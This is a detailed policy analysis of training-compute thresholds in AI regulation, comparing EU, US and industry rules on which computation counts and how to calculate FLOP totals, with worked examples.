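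A moving limit would make it harder for developers to plan. In a version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator bases the limit on the largest existing model and then keeps it constant for three months. But a big training run takes two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues, so a developer could start above the limit and finish below it. With a fixed number, a developer's lawyers can work out whether the rule applies before the company rents the chips.

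Under a ranking rule, a developer can't know its place until its rivals have finished training. A company that releases five versions of one large model might take up five of the 15 places, unless the rule defines when two versions count as one model. Erben and colleagues point out that frequent updates have made that distinction difficult.

The best design depends on the purpose of the law. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous after another company trains a larger one, so a law against a particular harm shouldn't stop covering models merely because they have fallen behind. The American laws define their target by deaths and property damage, which suits a fixed number better, though the number may have to fall as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As the Center for Data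 Innovation notes, that definition moves with the technology, although the Act's figure of 10^25 doesn't change automatically.

One argument for letting older models fall below the threshold, even when the harm is absolute, is that society may adapt to a capability, for example by using newer AI models to defend against it. Erben and colleagues count this as a reason to raise a threshold over time. But judging whether society has adapted to a particular danger requires examining that danger, because counting models doesn't show it.

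Their practical compromise is a fixed number that the regulator reviews often and sets high enough to last until the next review. Compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, so a threshold reviewed every six months must allow for roughly a doubling. The regulator could also publish the range it expects for future thresholds so that developers can plan.

### What a test of company size adds

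A compute threshold has become a poor way to exempt small companies, because a well-funded start-up can raise the money for a 10^25 FLOP training run, which Heim and Koessler estimated would cost about $7 million. If lawmakers add a second test based on the developer's revenue or spending, they can lower the compute threshold without placing the full duties on every company that crosses it.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed such a combination. The rules would cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The middle tier of the FRONTIER Act requires a model above 10^26 FLOP and sets lower financial thresholds, but developers must meet both of them: $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three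 years.

The two tests can give opposite results. A start-up that spends $350 million a year on AI, has earned $60 million over three years and trains a model above 10^26 would count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic's proposal would exempt it. Anthropic's proposal would cover a company with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year and trains a model with 5 × 10^25, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

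In Anthropic's proposal, the size test largely determines which companies are covered. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI can easily afford a $7 million training run, so nearly every company that builds large models and meets the spending test will also exceed the 10^25 compute threshold. The threshold mainly determines which of a company's models are covered, but Anthropic's wording on this is loose. The framework applies the threshold to developers, while Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, applies it to models. A lawyer for a large company with one model above the threshold and one below could read the two texts differently.

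Size tests need anti-avoidance rules too. The U.S. House bill counts a developer's revenue and spending together with those of its affiliates, so a large company can't get under the threshold by placing its model in a small subsidiary. It also checks the totals on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company could enter a higher tier during a training run.

The dollar amounts have no more scientific basis than the FLOP figures. In an earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic gave thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, as examples and asked start-ups for their views. Its proposed revenue threshold is now five times higher and matches the one in the state laws.

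Some experts would rely mainly on company size. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper argues that frontier rules should apply to organisations based on characteristics such as annual spending on AI research or compute, with less emphasis on individual models. This removes the need to decide which model a particular calculation belongs to. However, a small company with an unusually dangerous model would remain outside the rules until the company grew.

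### The American dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching a confidential draft bill to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the company's June framework. Independent evaluators would periodically examine each covered company and its frontier models, and the company could pay them.

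By the next day, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He said that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that smaller developers would struggle with costs that large laboratories could absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold.

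If the leading models do use 10^27, the threshold would also cover many models trained with far less compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only two models would exceed 10^27 by the end of 2026, while 77 would exceed 10^25. That supports Sacks on the number of models, but his warning is about companies. Anthropic's June framework would exempt any developer below both of its dollar amounts, however much compute the developer used. If the draft keeps that test, it would exempt most start-ups.

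Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the $500 million test. WIRED replied that a handful arguably could, because competitive models now require billions of dollars in capital. More may qualify as the industry grows, unless the government agency that would review Anthropic's criteria each year raises the amounts. Sacks's "eventually" is therefore plausible, but for "most of Silicon Valley" to qualify, far more companies would need research budgets above $1 billion or AI revenue above $500 million.

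Anthropic replied about the compute figure on 4 December. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some were trained with much less compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He concluded that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported California's law, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June.

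McCandlish's and Sacks's claims can both be true, because one company can train a model with 10^27 FLOP while another gets close to the same ability with a tenth or a twentieth of the compute. In that case, 10^25 FLOP is far below the compute used to train the largest models, but not necessarily far below that used to train the most capable ones. McCandlish's claim also counts against raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues advise, because most of the year's Claude models would then no longer have been automatically presumed to pose systemic risk.

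The comparison depends on what each figure includes. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that his figure includes post-training. Its coverage is therefore close to that of the American definitions, which count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It may still be lower than a European total, which also includes generating synthetic data. The 10^27 figure in Sacks's argument is not broken down by training stage.

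Two training runs that use the same chips for the same time can still have quite different compute totals if their number formats differ, because chips can do at least twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. In an earlier reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one group of Claude models, assuming 8-bit training. After McCandlish's statement, he thought it more likely that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers and considerably less compute. He still guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed 10^26 FLOP.

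McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute. If so, public counts of models above 10^26 may also be too high, because they rely on estimates for companies that keep their figures secret. This could be one reason the forecasts look high.

Anthropic wrote the draft that sets the threshold at 10^25 and would have to follow it, but McCandlish argues that this figure may burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He thinks Anthropic's training is more efficient, so the lower threshold would cover more Claude models, but he says he can't see the other companies' data. A lower threshold also doesn't by itself make a law stricter overall. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would need a court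 order to block a model.

To test Sacks's claim, Congress would need the revenue and AI spending of each company that has trained a model above 10^25. It could then count how many start-ups the draft covers now and how many it would cover if their spending kept growing. To test McCandlish's claim, it would need each model's compute by training stage and number format, and the models' results on the same tests of dangerous capabilities. If many models between 10^25 and 10^26 did as well on those tests as the largest ones, 10^26 would be too high. If only Anthropic's models did, it might be better to let the regulator add individual models below the threshold, as the EU does.

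On the same day as McCandlish's statement, Anthropic published its pre-training loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Combined with the compute used for each point, the curve would show how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, but it leaves out any gains from later reinforcement learning.

Congress has reason to get this data before it chooses a number, because the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. The EU's AI Office can already request part of this data. Erben and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used and supply that documentation on request, including for models below 10^25.

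## Deciding which computation counts

Before a developer can compare a model with a threshold, it has to know which computation to count. Pre-training clearly counts, but it is less clear whether to include the computation used to generate synthetic data, to train a larger model that this one learns from, or to run failed experiments. The same model can fall above or below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP depending on what the developer includes.

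The AI Act gives only a starting point. Recital 111 in its preamble covers computation used for activities that are meant to make the model more capable before deployment. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

### Four rulebooks

Industry published guidance first, through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The Forum's 2024 issue brief, *Measuring Training Compute*, recommends leaving out abandoned versions of a model and operations that the developer repeats only to save memory. It has no rule for synthetic data or distillation.

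Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, wanted to make the total harder to manipulate. They count everything a developer spends on a project leading up to the final system, but exempt openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Developers would have to itemise and justify all of this in a report that a regulator could audit.

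Erben and colleagues' rule for the Joint Research Centre, which they call "inclusion by default", counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. If it is doubtful whether a technique counts, the developer includes it if it either updates those parameters directly or creates inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state. Despite its name, the rule is much narrower than Casper's, because it excludes techniques that do neither. Developers could also skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

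The European Commission adopted the only official rulebook of the four, as an annex to its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The annex's general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It then lists exclusions, which the Commission says may change as technology evolves. On 1 May 2026, the guidelines' web page showed no amendment to the July 2025 text.

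Small developers can easily misapply the annex, because the two European thresholds use different totals. The Commission counts cumulative training compute toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates toward the 10^23 threshold. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate private training data and 8 × 10^22 to train a small model on it. Only the 8 × 10^22 counts toward the lower threshold, so the model falls below it, although the company used 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP altogether.

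### Training the model's own weights

Pre-training and fine-tuning change the weights directly, so they count everywhere. Fine-tuning used to add little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of its pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, they cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total.

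A developer can't restart the compute count by fine-tuning its own model. The AI Office proposed in its April 2025 draft that a developer's modification of its own model could create a distinct model if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to Orrick, the final guidelines instead treat fine-tuning by the original developer as part of the same model.

Casper and colleagues would exempt fine-tuning that only makes a model safer, such as teaching it to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can show that it adds no capability. They don't want a compute threshold to discourage safety work. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training can also improve capabilities. The Commission doesn't exempt safety training that changes the weights. When fine-tuning takes 1% of the total compute, an exemption would rarely change whether a model crosses the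 threshold, and it would give developers a reason to relabel other training as safety work.

Reinforcement learning is harder to count because much of the computation goes into the model's attempts at its tasks, before any weight changes.

Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, the system searched through possible continuations, guided by its neural network's predictions. The search produced a better move than the network's first guess, and that move became a training example. Searching took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, and training the network on the result took about 10^11, so counting only the weight updates would leave out more than 99% of the computation.

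Erben and colleagues count the computation AlphaGo Zero used for search. The positions it produced suited the network at that stage of training and would have been much less useful for training a different one, so the answer to their second question is yes. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but the same reasoning applies to a language model that writes thousands of attempted proofs and learns from the successful ones. The Commission's annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but under its general rule the computation for these attempts also counts, because they contribute to the model's capabilities.

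### Synthetic data

Using synthetic data can require computation for up to three steps: training the model that generates the data, running that model, and training the new model on the output. Casper and colleagues count all three unless the resources are openly available. The Commission counts running the generator and training on the output, provided the data is not public. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the training on the output if other developers could reuse the data.

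Their reason is that a stored dataset keeps its value, because a developer can use it to train several models or sell it, like a dataset written by people. They also point out that no fixed amount of computation corresponds to one synthetic example, because one developer may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100. But they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation. The legislature had answered part of the question before the Joint Research Centre assembled its experts, and the Commission followed its answer.

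The Commission tells developers to count discarded outputs, which accounts for varying rejection rates. In the earlier example, the 90 rejected solutions count because the developer had to generate all 100 to find the best 10. But the Commission excludes failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. Suppose a company generates five datasets by different methods, using 10^24 FLOP for each, then tests them on small models and keeps the best one. The annex doesn't settle whether the other four are rejected samples, which count, or failed experiments, which don't, a difference of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A sensible reading would count outputs that a filter rejects within one method and exclude methods that the developer abandoned.

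Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, and nobody can reconstruct the computation behind every page. But a developer could use the exemption to get around the rule by using 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a dataset, publishing it, and then training on it without counting that computation. The drawback for the developer is that competitors could also use the data. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could still count open resources that the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before it began developing the model.

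The compute used to generate private data still counts when a developer buys that data, but the total is less certain. In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office recognised that a buyer may be unable to calculate this compute directly and may not know how many outputs the seller rejected. It proposed accepting reasonable estimates if the developer documented the method.

### Merged and inherited weights

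Developers can build a new model by averaging the weights of several existing models or by training further from existing weights. The Commission counts the compute used to train those earlier weights toward the new model's total. Otherwise a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, copy its weights into a "new" model, and continue training with the compute count reset to zero.

Erben and colleagues give more detailed instructions for merging. If two models share a base, the developer should count the base once and then add the separate training of each. Suppose the base took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and each of two specialised copies took another 10^24. The merged model's total is 8 × 10^24. Adding the two models' full totals would count the base twice and give 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The Commission's annex has no explicit instruction to count a shared base once, but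 counting the computation that took place gives the same result.

Erben and colleagues recommend a different rule when a developer assembles separately trained models into a mixture of experts. They would count only the largest model's training compute, because combining existing abilities doesn't necessarily create new ones. A mixture of ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would then count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In its draft, the AI Office proposed adding up the compute of all the models, which would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The final annex no longer mentions mixtures of experts but still covers combined weights, so adding up the compute seems the safer reading. Erben and colleagues admit that their rule could help a developer hide compute, although they saw no evidence of anyone doing this.

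The Frontier Model Forum treats combined models as one model only if the developer trains them further together. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter count as two models, even though users experience them as one product.

Openly published weights divide the rulebooks again. Casper and colleagues exempt them along with other open resources, while the Commission exempts public synthetic data but has no matching exemption for public weights. The two kinds of resource do differ in one respect. Synthetic text may be impossible to recognise among other text, but a developer knows which weights it downloaded. (When one company modifies another's finished model, the EU applies a separate test.)

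### Parent models and reward models

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a parent model. These outputs may be finished answers or "soft labels", the parent's probabilities for every possible next token. Soft labels carry more information than the answer alone.

The Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent. It doesn't mention running the parent to produce its outputs in that exclusion, and under the rule on synthetic data that compute counts if the outputs are private. Erben and colleagues also count only the compute used to run a parent that no longer changes, and they list distillation with soft labels among the techniques to include. That example doesn't fit their second question very well, because such a parent gives the same probabilities for a given text whatever state the student is in, so a developer could store the labels and reuse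 them. The experts themselves list distillation among the problems that still need work.

Reinforcement learning often needs helper models. A reward model scores the main model's answers, for example by predicting which one people would prefer, and a value function estimates how well an attempt is going. The Commission excludes the compute used to train both. Running a reward model isn't on the list of exclusions, so that compute should count under the general rule.

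Erben and colleagues would also count the computation used to train a helper model if it trains alongside the main model and the two influence each other. Value functions are often trained this way, so this criterion would probably include some of the computation that the Commission explicitly excludes.

The post-training of Tülu 405B by the research institute AllenAI is a related case. Its developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. Several models, including Tülu itself, answered a set of prompts. Another capable model, such as GPT-4o, graded the answers, and the developers used the grades to form the pairs. A frozen copy of Tülu then calculated how likely it would have been to give each answer. The final training step compared those likelihoods with those of the model being trained.

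Erben and colleagues exclude the prompts, answers and grades, because anyone could reuse them to train another model. They include the frozen copy's calculations, which are useful only for this model, and the final training. Together, the included calculations and training took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/80,000 of Tülu's total of 4 × 10^25. The average test score was 61.2 with this post-training step and 58.2 without it. Counting such a step makes almost no difference to the total, but Erben and colleagues warn that post-training that uses so little compute can still strengthen particular abilities that matter for systemic risk.

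### Work that leaves nothing in the weights

Evaluations measure a model without changing it, and the Commission excludes them from the compute count if they are purely diagnostic. Tests may not be purely diagnostic if a developer saves twenty versions of a model during training and uses the scores to choose which one to release, because they then affect how capable the released model is. Few developers will have to resolve this question, since tests usually need little compute compared with training.

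Failed experiments can use a lot of compute. The AI Office's draft excluded research, prototypes and small test runs that came before the large pre-training run. The Commission's final guidelines instead exclude computation that improves the model only through lessons learnt by humans. If engineers run a hundred small experiments and use only what they learn about training methods, the compute doesn't count, but if they start the main run from the weights of one of those experiments, that experiment's compute does.

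This wording assumes that people do the research. If an AI agent ran the experiments and adjusted the training method itself, with no human learning anything, the exclusion would not clearly apply.

Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches because excluding them lets developers leave large parts of the work out of their reports. They accept that it is unclear whether basic research should count. Their rule would describe the project more fully but the model less accurately. Two companies could train identical models by the same final method, and the one whose early attempts failed would report more compute.

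Recomputation raises a similar problem. During the forward pass, the computer produces intermediate results, called activations, which it needs again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so repeating every forward pass adds about a third to the total. A model that needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP would then use 1.2 × 10^25.

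The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission exclude these repeated operations, because they save memory without improving the model. Casper and colleagues would include them, along with multiplications by zero, on the principle that developers should count what the hardware actually did. The exclusion seems right for a measure of capability, because two companies with identical models shouldn't fall on opposite sides of the threshold just because one has chips with less memory.

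The table compares the four rulebooks. The last column refers to the EU's 10^25 threshold.

| Computation | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, except training only for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | No specific rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the general rule |
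| Generating private synthetic data | No specific rule | Yes | No, if reusable | Yes, including discarded outputs |
| Generating public synthetic data | No specific rule | No, unless the developer released it recently | No | No |
| Training merged or inherited weights | Yes, if the developer trains the parts further together | Yes, unless openly available | Yes, with a shared base counted once; only the largest part of a mixture of experts | Yes |
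| Training the parent in distillation | No specific rule | Yes, unless openly available | No | No |
| Training reward models | No specific rule | Yes | Only if they train together with the main model | No |
| Evaluations | No specific rule | Yes, except tests only for safety | No | No, if purely diagnostic |
| Failed experiments | No | Yes | No | No, if only people learn from them |
| Recomputed activations | No | Yes | Not on the list of exclusions | No |

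### The shorter American list

California's SB 53 lists the same activities as the Illinois bill, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The computation for these activities is added together, so a model can become a frontier model after its release. For example, if a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

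California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, handled later development differently. Casper and colleagues note that it had a secondary threshold for additional work on a model the bill already covered. This threshold accounts for how considerably a modest amount of extra training can change a very capable model.

The current state definitions leave much more to interpretation than the Commission's annex does. "Reinforcement learning" presumably includes generating the attempts, since the method can't work without them. It is less clear whether the definitions cover synthetic data, reward models and merged weights. New York dropped its provision on distilled models, though the state's new office could still make rules clarifying what counts.

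### A model improved mainly by reinforcement learning

The differences between the rulebooks come from three considerations: whether the computation changed the weights, whether it made the model more capable, and whether anyone can trace it. Erben and colleagues rely mostly on whether it changed the weights. The Commission starts with capability and then makes exceptions, some for computation that is hard to trace.

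Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses 5 × 10^24 to generate attempts at programming and mathematics problems and 10^24 to update the weights. Without the attempts, the total would be 7 × 10^24, and the company would not have to notify the Commission. With them, the total is 1.2 × 10^25. Casper's principles, the Joint Research Centre experts' questions and the Commission's general rule all support counting the attempts.

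Suppose an earlier reinforcement learning run used 3 × 10^24 FLOP but went wrong, and the company restarted from the pre-trained weights. The failed run doesn't count under the Commission's exclusions if engineers only learnt which settings to avoid. But if they saved the successful attempts and later trained the model on them, the compute used to generate those attempts counts towards the total. By the logic of the Commission's example with 100 samples, the compute used to generate the unsuccessful attempts counts too, because the company selected the successful ones from the full set.

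Running an automatic test is part of training when it checks a program during reinforcement learning and the result changes the weights, but it is diagnostic evaluation when the same test checks the finished model. A developer therefore needs to record why it ran each job as well as how much computation the job used.

Erben and colleagues' 20% allowance could cause trouble here too. They chose 20% because two common ways of estimating compute still differed by nearly that much after averaging. The allowance is meant for minor operations, but it could come close to covering all of DeepSeek-R1's post-training, which took about 20% of the model's compute and gave it much of its reasoning ability. The regulator could still ask for the post-training figure, but only if it knew that this stage was important.

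### A small model distilled from a very large one

Suppose a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It then uses 10^24 FLOP to generate private training examples with the parent, and 4 × 10^24 to train a small student model on them. The student's cumulative total is 5 × 10^24 under the Commission's annex, half the EU threshold. Under the JRC experts' recommendation, it is 4 × 10^24 if the examples are reusable text. Under Casper's principles, it is 5.05 × 10^26, about a hundred times the Commission's figure.

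Casper and colleagues call the exclusion of the parent's compute a "distillation loophole". The student can be far more capable than its own training compute suggests, because the most compute-intensive learning took place in the parent. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted training budget of about $6 million leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, one of the models it learnt from. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could put most of its computation into a parent it never releases and sell only the student.

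The parent model's training contributes to the student's capabilities, so it should count under the Commission's general rule. The annex gives no reason for excluding it, but people commonly defend the exclusion in two ways.

Adding a parent model's compute to its student's total can count the same training twice. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3's pre-trained base, so adding R1's full total to V3's would include that pre-training twice. Counting the shared base once can fix this, as with merged models. If one parent has ten students, including its compute in all ten totals does no harm in itself, because a threshold applies to each model separately. But if the parent exceeded the threshold, every student would too, however small it was. A model that runs on a phone and suggests the next word in a message would have the same classification as its parent. The total would then show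 where the student's training data came from, but would be a poor measure of how much the student had learnt.

The other defence is that the compute behind a source model is hard to trace. A company that trains a new model on answers bought from a competitor's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into the competitor's model. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a training dataset whose makers used 17 different models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Even with complete records, nobody knows how to convert the improvement from each source model into a share of that model's training compute. Casper and colleagues would accept estimates, but an estimate of a competitor's undisclosed compute could easily be wrong by more than the new model's total compute.

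Difficulty tracing the parent model's compute is a weaker reason for not counting it when the same company trained both models, since the company has both sets of records. Distillation with soft labels usually requires access to the parent's detailed probabilities, so the developer has often trained the parent or downloaded its weights. Hiding compute in an unreleased parent would also be easiest for a company that trained both models.

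A regulator could deal with student models without adding the parent's compute to the student's. A developer would report the student's compute as the Commission now defines it, and separately list any parent above 10^25 FLOP that the developer had also trained. The itemised reports proposed by Casper and colleagues could include this entry. The regulator could then test the student directly and decide whether it belongs with the most capable models. Under the present annex, the student's own total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP gives the AI Office no reason to examine it.

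## Calculating a model's training compute

Once a developer knows which computation counts, it has to express weeks of work on thousands of chips as a single number. It can calculate that number from the chips used or from the model's design. The European Commission accepts either method, or any other that is accurate enough. Using both is worthwhile near a threshold, because a mistake in one often makes the two results disagree.

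### Starting from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, and H is one chip's top speed, in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the average share of that top speed that the chips reached. C is in FLOP because multiplying operations per second by seconds gives a number of operations.

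The Commission's annex applies this formula to "Model H", a language model with a billion parameters. According to its developer, training took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. That figure already combines N and L, since 370 chips running for 1,000 hours do the same work as 3,700 chips running for 100. The annex takes the H100's top speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second and assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

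The annex gives 6.5 × 10^23, apparently because someone cut off the remaining digits instead of rounding. The difference doesn't matter for a model so far above the 10^23 threshold, but the annex's image generator is closer to it. Its 200,000 hours on A100 chips come to 1.08 × 10^23 with the Commission's own inputs, which is slightly above the threshold. The annex gives 10^23, which is exactly at the threshold.

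Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four inputs. Erben and colleagues put the normal range for training language models at 20% to 60%, so an outsider who knows only the chips and the hours could be wrong about the compute by a factor of three. Even frequent breakdowns can have little effect on utilisation. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, and this lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%.

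If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

### Starting from the model's design

The architecture-based method needs no information about chips. For a standard language model, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. The backward pass takes about 4 because it involves two calculations, each about as much work as the forward pass. The first calculates how the prediction error depends on each parameter, so that the computer can adjust that parameter. The second calculates how the error depends on the output of the previous layer, so that the computer can continue backward through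 the model.

"Model A" in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

D counts a token each time the model trains on it. The developer of "Model G" had only 61 billion tokens but trained on them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion and the total compute is about 1.6 × 10^23. Using 61 billion for D would give 9.5 × 10^20, which is less than a hundredth of the threshold, even though the model exceeds it.

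The 6 is too high when a developer freezes part of a model, leaving some parameters unchanged while training the rest. Erben and colleagues count 4 operations for a frozen parameter, because the computer skips the step that would adjust it. If a developer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and freezes 90 billion of the parameters, the total is 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 6 × 10^23 by the simple formula.

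The formula also leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each token with others in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text. Its omission accounts for most of the 6% gap between the simple and detailed estimates for Llama 3.1 405B. That model trained mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens but used texts of 131,000 tokens for about 5% of its training. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if developers start training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

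The Commission's test for when developers can safely use the simple formula seems to contain a mistake. According to a footnote, a model is large enough if it has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, that is about 11,000 parameters. Even the smallest model in the annex has 600 million, so every model passes and the test is useless.

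The comparison makes sense if "parameters" is replaced by the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. In a standard design, the ratio of the attention compute the formula omits to the compute it counts is roughly the text length divided by 12 times the width. For a model with a width of 16,000, the omitted compute adds about 4% with texts of 8,000 tokens but 68% with texts of 131,000. A developer who relied on the footnote could badly underestimate the compute used in a training run on long texts.

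### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P should count only those active parameters. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. With the 40 billion active parameters, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Counting all 600 billion would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the threshold.

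The AI Office's April 2025 draft covered this by defining P as the parameters "active per forward pass". The final annex defines P as the total number of parameters and offers the formula only for "some dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. This is correct, but a hurried reader could miss the restriction to dense models and use the total for a mixture of experts. The annex has no separate formula for such models, but it gives compute as the number of passes multiplied by the operations in each pass. That means counting active parameters, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

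The draft's wording would also be clearer if it said "active per token", because a single forward pass can process thousands of tokens, which together may use every expert in the model.

The hardware-based method needs no such adjustment, since a chip spends no operations on the experts that a token skips.

### Which method to trust

Experts disagree about which method is better. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based one for regulation. It works for any training technique, and developers can use it without revealing the model's design or the amount of training data, which they tend to guard more closely than chip hours. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief accepts both methods but describes the architecture-based one as more precise and often preferable.

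Under the EU's counting rules, the architecture-based method is better for calculating the final figure. The Commission excludes certain computation, such as evaluations and recomputed activations, which a record of chip hours doesn't separate from the rest. If two programs share a chip, the developer can't measure the utilisation of each. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that only the architecture-based method is detailed enough for a rule that treats techniques differently. The hardware-based method is therefore most useful as a check.

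Epoch AI compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4. That is close enough for studying trends over several powers of ten, but it can determine whether a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the European threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that falls closer to the lower one.

The check is also not fully independent, because developers commonly calculate utilisation from the number of tokens their chips process per second, multiplying by 6 × P to convert tokens into operations. When they do, N × L × H × U is just 6 × P × D in another form. If the two totals agree, the company has recorded its tokens and hours consistently, but it could still have used the wrong P in both. To catch that error, it needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' operation counters or a similar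 training run.

### A model close to 10^25

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the European threshold. Of those tokens, 3 trillion are private synthetic data, which the company made by having another model of the same size generate 30 trillion tokens and keeping the best tenth. Generating text requires only forward passes, so each token takes 2 × P operations instead of 6 × P.

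| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating the 3 trillion tokens kept | 2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating the 27 trillion tokens discarded | 2 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13 | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.5 × 10^25 |

If the company counts only the data it kept, the total is 9.6 × 10^24 and the model stays below the threshold. Under the Commission's rule, the company must also count the discarded data, which brings the total to 1.5 × 10^25, so it has to notify the Commission.

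For the generation steps, P is the size of the model that writes the data. A generator with 400 billion parameters would have used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the threshold before training began. The forward passes the generator uses to read its prompts presumably count too. In the original example, reading 10 trillion tokens of prompts would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the total.

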